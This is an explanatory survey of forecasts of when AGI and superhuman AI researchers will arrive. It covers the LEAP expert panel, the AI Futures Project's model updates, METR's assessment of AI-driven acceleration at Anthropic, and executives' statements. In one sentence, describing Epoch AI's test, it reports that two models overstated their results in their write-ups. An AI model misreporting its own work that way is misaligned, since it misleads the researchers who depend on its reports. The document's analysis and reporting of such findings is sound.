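The median expert had also put the chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. A quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This early success is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at only 7%. The panel was still closer than the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December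 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

Forecasts about the economy have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Panellists slightly underestimated the share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (they forecast 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%). LEAP's definition of AGI covers whole occupations, many of which involve work that is harder to check than a proof or a program. The panel's errors on tests are therefore a good reason to expect AGI earlier than it forecast, but we can't infer from them how much earlier.

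In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines their forecasts on the 38 questions that could be answered by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests.

### The wording error of 2025

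In its first results, announced in November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

The institute had asked for forecasts of vote shares, not for those probabilities. Its question was what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for what had happened. A forecast vote share can differ greatly from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

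We can't work out a panellist's probability of rapid progress from their answer alone. Two panellists could both answer 23% while holding different views. One believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, so she gives the average vote she expects. The other is certain that progress will be moderate, so his probability of rapid progress is zero, but he thinks 23% of his colleagues will call it rapid anyway. The first panellist could also reasonably have answered 0%, because she thinks the most likely result is that nobody chooses "rapid".

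Because there was no option below "slow", it was the "best match" even for someone who expected less progress than that scenario described. The slow scenario already included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could unload a dishwasher.

Readers pointed out the problem within days, and the institute corrected its announcement on 25 November. According to the new text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The old wording still appears in an automatic summary beneath the announcement. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that many panellists probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated and nothing reminded them what they were being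 asked. If so, the answers mix vote shares with probabilities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

The institute's team defended the format because it produces answers they can later score, and said the error didn't affect the main findings. The forecasts of test scores and time horizons do seem unaffected, since they came from separate questions. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will think in the future, but it avoids the confusion by asking directly for the *probability* that a majority will agree. For the scenarios, titotal recommends asking for a probability and adding separate questions for scoring.

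### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with risk. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

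| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. Panellists also put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

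Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Experts most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. As with AGI, the dates are conditional. Experts gave even odds that such a disaster would happen by 2035 if it happens at all, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then (0.62 × 0.5).

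Small probabilities like those in the table can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a study the institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million. The fivefold ratio is probably more reliable than the 2% or the 10%, since panellists used the same format for both scenarios and any distortion should affect both answers similarly.

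The ratio compares two imagined worlds that may differ in more than the speed of AI. Panellists who imagined rapid progress by 2030 might also have imagined laxer regulation or more hostile governments, and included those dangers in their estimates. Deliberately slowing AI might therefore reduce the risk by less than a factor of five, or by more if the slowdown came with better safety work.

The slow scenario is also becoming hard to believe. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which is more than a capable assistant could do. Robots remain well short of the rapid scenario, so the world of 2030 may fit neither description. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' figures without any assumption about the pace of progress, which are 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050.

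### From speed to rivalry

These forecasts support the race claim only if rivalry speeds up AI progress, which the Wave 9 scenarios leave open. As a rough calculation, suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. The experts' figures for 2050 (1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and 2% overall) then imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, and the risk by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If competition between the United States and China raised the chance of rapid progress to 35%, the risk would rise to 4.8%.

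An extra 0.8 percentage points of risk is small compared with the range of expert opinion, but it would be an enormous danger for any government to add knowingly. This calculation covers only the effect of speed. Skimping on testing or attacking a rival's data centres could make a race more dangerous even if AI arrived no sooner.

The institute's launch post listed security and geopolitics as the next topic after AI research, and the panel had completed that wave by the spring of 2026. The institute's summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 mention the subject but don't repeat any forecast from that wave about the United States and China.

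Two other questions in Wave 9 do concern governments. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because both models had already been released.

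The other question was about democracy. Among the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes China and Russia as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert saw a chance of about 25% that at least two of the other eight would join them. Panellists who gave high probabilities argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Supporters of racing often say that democracies must win to protect democracy. The panel's answer is a reason to doubt that a fast win would be enough, but it isn't evidence about what a Chinese lead would do, because nobody asked the panellists to compare the two.

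### The price of going slowly

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the institute asked about benefits under the same two kinds of scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these medians for experts:

| | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
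| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected rich economies to grow 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. They expected poorer countries to gain less, with growth near 6%, about the rate of the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty. Most forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between the two scenarios.

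Expected deaths give a crude way to compare these benefits with the risk. Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of the world's roughly eight billion people, so the added risk is at least 64 million expected deaths. The difference in deaths from the three diseases is about 1.1 million a year, or 55 million if it lasted from 2050 to 2100. The totals are close, but both are incomplete. The first assumes the minimum death toll for a catastrophe and ignores the possibility of extinction, while the second leaves out cancer, heart disease and everything else that AI might help to cure.

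## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, from AI 2027 to November 2026

LEAP's panellists give a date and then explain it, whereas model-based forecasters first write down how they think AI progress works. They then estimate the inputs, such as how fast computing power grows or how much AI already speeds up programmers, and calculate a date from them.

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. The following winter it pushed its dates back by several years, then during 2026 it moved them earlier again. In its latest update, on 10 November, every author forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

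A model-based forecast is easier to correct than a poll, because the forecasters can find the input that was wrong and change it. The AI Futures Project did this publicly four times in twelve months. But most of the inputs are still somebody's judgement, and the forecasters don't fully trust the results. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the model gave Halstead a 70% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030. He lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for things that nobody had thought of. The published dates therefore combine the model's results with the opinions of a few people who work together.

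### How AI would speed up its own development

AI research needs people to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to test the ideas. In the group's model, AI first takes over the coding, so researchers can test ideas sooner. This speeds up progress only to a point, because a company has a limited number of chips for experiments. AI helps more if it can also choose the right experiments, a skill the group calls *research taste*. Once its taste exceeds that of the best human researchers, AI can do the whole job, and each generation does the research that produces the next.

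Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If that happens faster than the AI researchers improve, progress slows down again; otherwise, there is an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against confusing whether an explosion will happen with how soon AI will do all the research, since full automation could come early without leading to one.

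The group forecasts several milestones along the way:

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | Enough coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for it |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Enough research that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI |
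| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans |

In its charts, the group uses "AGI" only for TED-AI. An automated coder might be useless at law or medicine, so a headline that calls it AGI makes the forecast sound much bolder than it is. TED-AI is closest to LEAP's definition of AGI because both exclude physical work, but TED-AI requires greater ability.

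### What AI 2027 predicted

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the *AI 2027* scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and wrote another the same way. The published version has two endings, one in which the leading company slows down and one in which it keeps racing. Scott Alexander, the co-author, also graded the AI Impacts forecasts.

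In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide error margins. It assumed no increase in the computing power used for training, so the year's progress would have to come from better methods.

In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 for the median, the date by which AGI was as likely as not to arrive. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The actual gap was similar for at least one author, Eli Lifland, whose median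 for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028.

The coding forecast in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains.

The blogger titotal, who also wrote about LEAP's wording error, published a critique of this model. In the group's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school, for example, is expensive up front and pays off over a career, so a student who enrols is already relying on an assumption about when AGI will arrive. This is a good reason to have some forecast, but it doesn't show that this model's forecast was better than a guess.

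### Later dates in December, earlier dates in April

The AI Futures Project replaced its model at the end of 2025. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That estimate became the main point of dispute eleven months later.

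Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the dates part of the way back:

| Even odds of an automated coder by | Winter 2025–26 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland's estimate was 4.5. Kokotajlo had also required an automated coder to succeed four times out of five on tasks that would take a person three working years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year.

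A rough calculation shows how much such a date depends on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. In April 2026 the record at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year, which is about 2,000 hours, takes 10.4 doublings. At four months each, that is about three and a half years, which gives a date in autumn 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 10.4 doublings take 27 months, which gives a date in mid-2028.

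The 10% is only an illustration, but the group's model allows the doublings to get shorter. One argument for this is that an AI that could do coding tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of them takes only 40 months. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that people strongly disagree about how quickly the doublings should shorten, that the answer can change the forecast enormously, and that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

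### The August model and its three methods

They therefore looked for other ways to forecast an automated coder and preferred one based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

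The weak input is the present uplift. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, put it at 4 on average. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers fixed gives these dates:

| Current uplift | Doublings needed | Automated coder by |
|---|---|---|
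| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's employees) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The third method extrapolated revenue, on the theory that companies pay more for AI that does more of their work. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

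Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The group changed its mind because of news from Anthropic, one of the companies in the AI race. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most information about the technology's risks has come from the companies themselves, so an outside assessment is unusual.

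METR's main evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic has its own version of an index created by Epoch AI, and METR measured how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 compared with the previous nineteen months. The fullest summary of the results is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

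| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The measured tasks are well specified and have clear answers, and METR doesn't know how far the result applies to messier work.

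METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster. It guesses that AI itself now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Readers can't check the reasons for this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from using the evidence to speed up their own work.

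METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR found that AI gave Anthropic's researchers a great deal of help but had not replaced them. Even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and researchers there reported only "signs of life".

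### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate gives a similar figure when 80% of the speed-up is attributed to AI. Because speed-ups multiply, a doubling can be split into a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, for AI and a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, for everything else. Simple proportion gives AI a factor of 1.72, which is 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate.

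The choice of formula matters much less than the two numbers that go into it:

| Total speed-up | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 |

All of these are within or close to what METR considers plausible. A speed-up of 1.23 would have surprised few people who follow the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. A speed-up of 1.7 surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. The 1.7 figure also put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure, although the group had judged in August that events were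 moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

A factor of 1.7 sounds modest, and AI can double a programmer's output without doing anything so dramatic to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the effect on researchers has to be much larger than the effect on progress. She works at METR but took no part in the report. Her argument starts from a full doubling of progress and goes roughly like this:

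1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, a doubling of overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Better methods need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when the compute for experiments is fixed. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
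3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. After several months it might be about ten times the old level.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside their building. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her result. The match is encouraging, but her range is wide, and METR's earlier study shows that people's impressions of a speed-up can differ greatly from the measured one.

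### Six routes to a date

The November update came out only five days after METR's report, and the authors warned that it might contain modelling errors. They didn't rely on one calculation. Their estimates for a superhuman AI researcher were:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
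| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group runs its model many times, varying the inputs because it is unsure of them. It then discards every run in which AI isn't speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looks at when a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the rest. This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence, but it treats METR's uncertain guess as fact. It also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model in August, and a model is least trustworthy in its unlikely runs. When the group also required a speed-up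 of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

Most of the other methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so the authors think their dates may be too late. But employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates too early. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only by assuming that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips, which is disputed. The methods also share much of their evidence, nearly all of it from one company, so the six dates are not independent forecasts.

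After weighing these results, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Even the lowest of these is higher than the LEAP panel's conditional 25% for AGI by 2039.

### Experiments, and the step from research to everything else

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power that goes into building the final model. A company also uses chips to test ideas along the way. The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues, in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of them once AI made its researchers faster, because a researcher with ten times as many ideas needs somewhere to test them. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

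software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. If a company also doubles its research compute, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that correcting for the added compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. The speed-up due to AI would then be under 1.41, not 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Progress would also depend on the supply of chips, which can't grow as quickly as software can be copied. AI would still matter, since on his account the extra chips were worth buying only because AI could use them.

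Tadepalli (2026) also objects, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that the group's model treats TED-AI as one more result of automated AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI research will be automated soon. But they doubt that this would quickly give AI the skills of a surgeon's adviser or a diplomat, because the data for such skills come from outside the laboratory. METR studied only AI research, so its report can't settle this disagreement. The objection applies to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI, not to the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

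*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) tries to quantify the problem with a modified version of the group's model. It adds an account of how researchers divide their time, but its main change is to split research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a method that works in a small test will also work at full scale, which AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The other is judging whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the group's model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the harder-to-check skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the modified model forecasts TED-AI in February 2029, twenty months later than the June 2027 date it gives if both skills improve equally fast. The half is a guess, but so is the three when applied to this skill.

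Some people who take the METR report very seriously still find the group's conclusion too confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence from other companies

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although the effect should be visible outside Anthropic if AI were doubling the pace of progress everywhere. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this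 to more computing power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the help had grown quickly in a few weeks, or if he was using "major factor" loosely. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, but it is older. It is at least a reason not to apply Anthropic's number to the whole industry.

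On 22 November OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown. The record clearly shows that something at OpenAI changed, but not how much of the change AI caused, so it supports METR's finding of faster progress better than its 80% figure.

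Growth in time horizons sped up before 2026 and has stayed at roughly the same fast pace since. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time nearer 3.5 months by early 2026, or about tenfold growth a year. On 20 November METR put it at about 3.6 months, with the best public models completing tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. This measure covers public models, however, and METR's index estimate is as high as 1.9 partly because of Anthropic's unreleased ones.

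In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested research ability more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

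This is compatible with METR's report, since an assistant can save researchers most of their working day without being able to come up with their best ideas. It is harder to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher arriving in February 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on research taste continuing to improve quickly. One test on one problem is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that in autumn 2026 the models still lacked some of the ability that matters most.

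### China in the scenario and in the forecast

*AI 2027* also describes a race between the United States and China, and its predictions about China have been less accurate than those about coding. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese Communist Party has merged the country's AI projects and made buying computing power a high priority. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that this did not seem to have happened. They thought the predicted six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was about right, and cited an analysis that put it at four months.

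In November the authors added that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A lead of a few months would then be worth very little. But if American officials expect a theft, they may want to use the system before it happens, which would leave less time to test it.

The authors want companies to pause before that point and governments to follow with an international agreement. Their dates assume that neither happens. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. At the time, METR was still working inside Anthropic to measure how much faster the company was moving.

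## Statements by company heads and scientists, and how forecasts have scored

News stories about when AGI will arrive often quote the head of an AI company. These executives seldom give a probability or explain how they arrived at a date, and each defines AGI somewhat differently.

### What the company heads expect

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On 3 September 2026 the company launched a model called GPT-6 Astra and said it probably marked the arrival of AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He was vaguer when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual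 concept". He also pointed out that declaring AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft but no longer does.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a podcast released on 6 December, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman gave no firm date and wanted governments to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Altman was not confident that nothing would go wrong if a company started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input.

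Altman had sounded more subdued in an August interview, which the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to transform the software industry quickly, but he admitted in the interview that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still clicks through his email and copies and pastes by hand, although he has OpenAI's coding agent. The two interviews are compatible, since one was about what AI will be able to do and the other about how soon people will use it.

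Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that such a model could be as little as one or two years away, but might also take considerably longer. Early 2027 is the early end of his range, not his median. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, a more recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, lists five things Amodei wants AI legislation to include.

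Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has the most demanding definition of the four executives discussed here: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He also changed his forecast twice in 2026. The Chinese news site The Paper lists his statements in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026):

| Date of statement | What Hassabis said | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
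| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, with an error of at most one year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Four months passed between the last two statements, so the window would have moved slightly closer even if he had learned nothing. But the middle of his range also moved about 14 months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. 澎湃新闻 attributes part of the change to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, which was preparing for its first human trials. Those preparations are good evidence of progress in biology, but only weak evidence that AI will soon match every ability of the human mind. His AI company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress that same month.

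Hassabis has proposed a way to tell whether he is right. His "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala mentions in *'It's Soon'*, is whether an AI that knew only the physics of about 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. In InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the same interview, Hassabis says that today's models still lack consistent reasoning and original ideas.

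Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. In March 2024 he had given 2025 and 2029 for the same two milestones, so his forecasts have moved later, while Hassabis's date has come closer.

### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the AAAI survey

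Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton used to think AGI was 30 to 50 years away. At a conference in August 2025 he called five to twenty years "a reasonable bet", or 2030 to 2045. In 2023 Bengio gave the same range for superhuman AI, or 2028 to 2043. Both men warn that AI could escape human control, but their ranges are wide. They include, or nearly include, Hassabis's October forecast and extend well into the 2040s.

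LeCun thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by getting larger, because they learn from text and don't understand the physical world. He left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of system. He also rejects the term AGI, since he considers human intelligence highly specialised. In December 2025 Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

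Brockman takes the opposite view of language models. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says that the debate about how far text models can go is over and that they will reach AGI. OpenAI had given up video generation to concentrate on text models, and each man's company depends on his view being right.

Most AI researchers who responded to a survey published in March 2025 were closer to LeCun's view. In the survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

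Since then, AI has advanced faster than most researchers expected. In March 2025, Todd identified four sources of progress: training on more text, training by trial and error, giving a model more time to think, and building models into agents that can use tools. All four were still working by October 2026. If all four count as "current approaches", the majority now looks too pessimistic about how far those approaches would go. But a respondent who had only larger language models in mind could say that trial-and-error training was what had been missing.

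The survey provides little evidence about when AGI might arrive. Its question had no deadline, and someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". AI also hasn't yet met the stricter definitions of AGI, so the respondents could still be right under those definitions.

### Changes of mind in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic prompted many people to revise their forecasts. Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the American defense publication Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027 because of a possible intelligence explosion.

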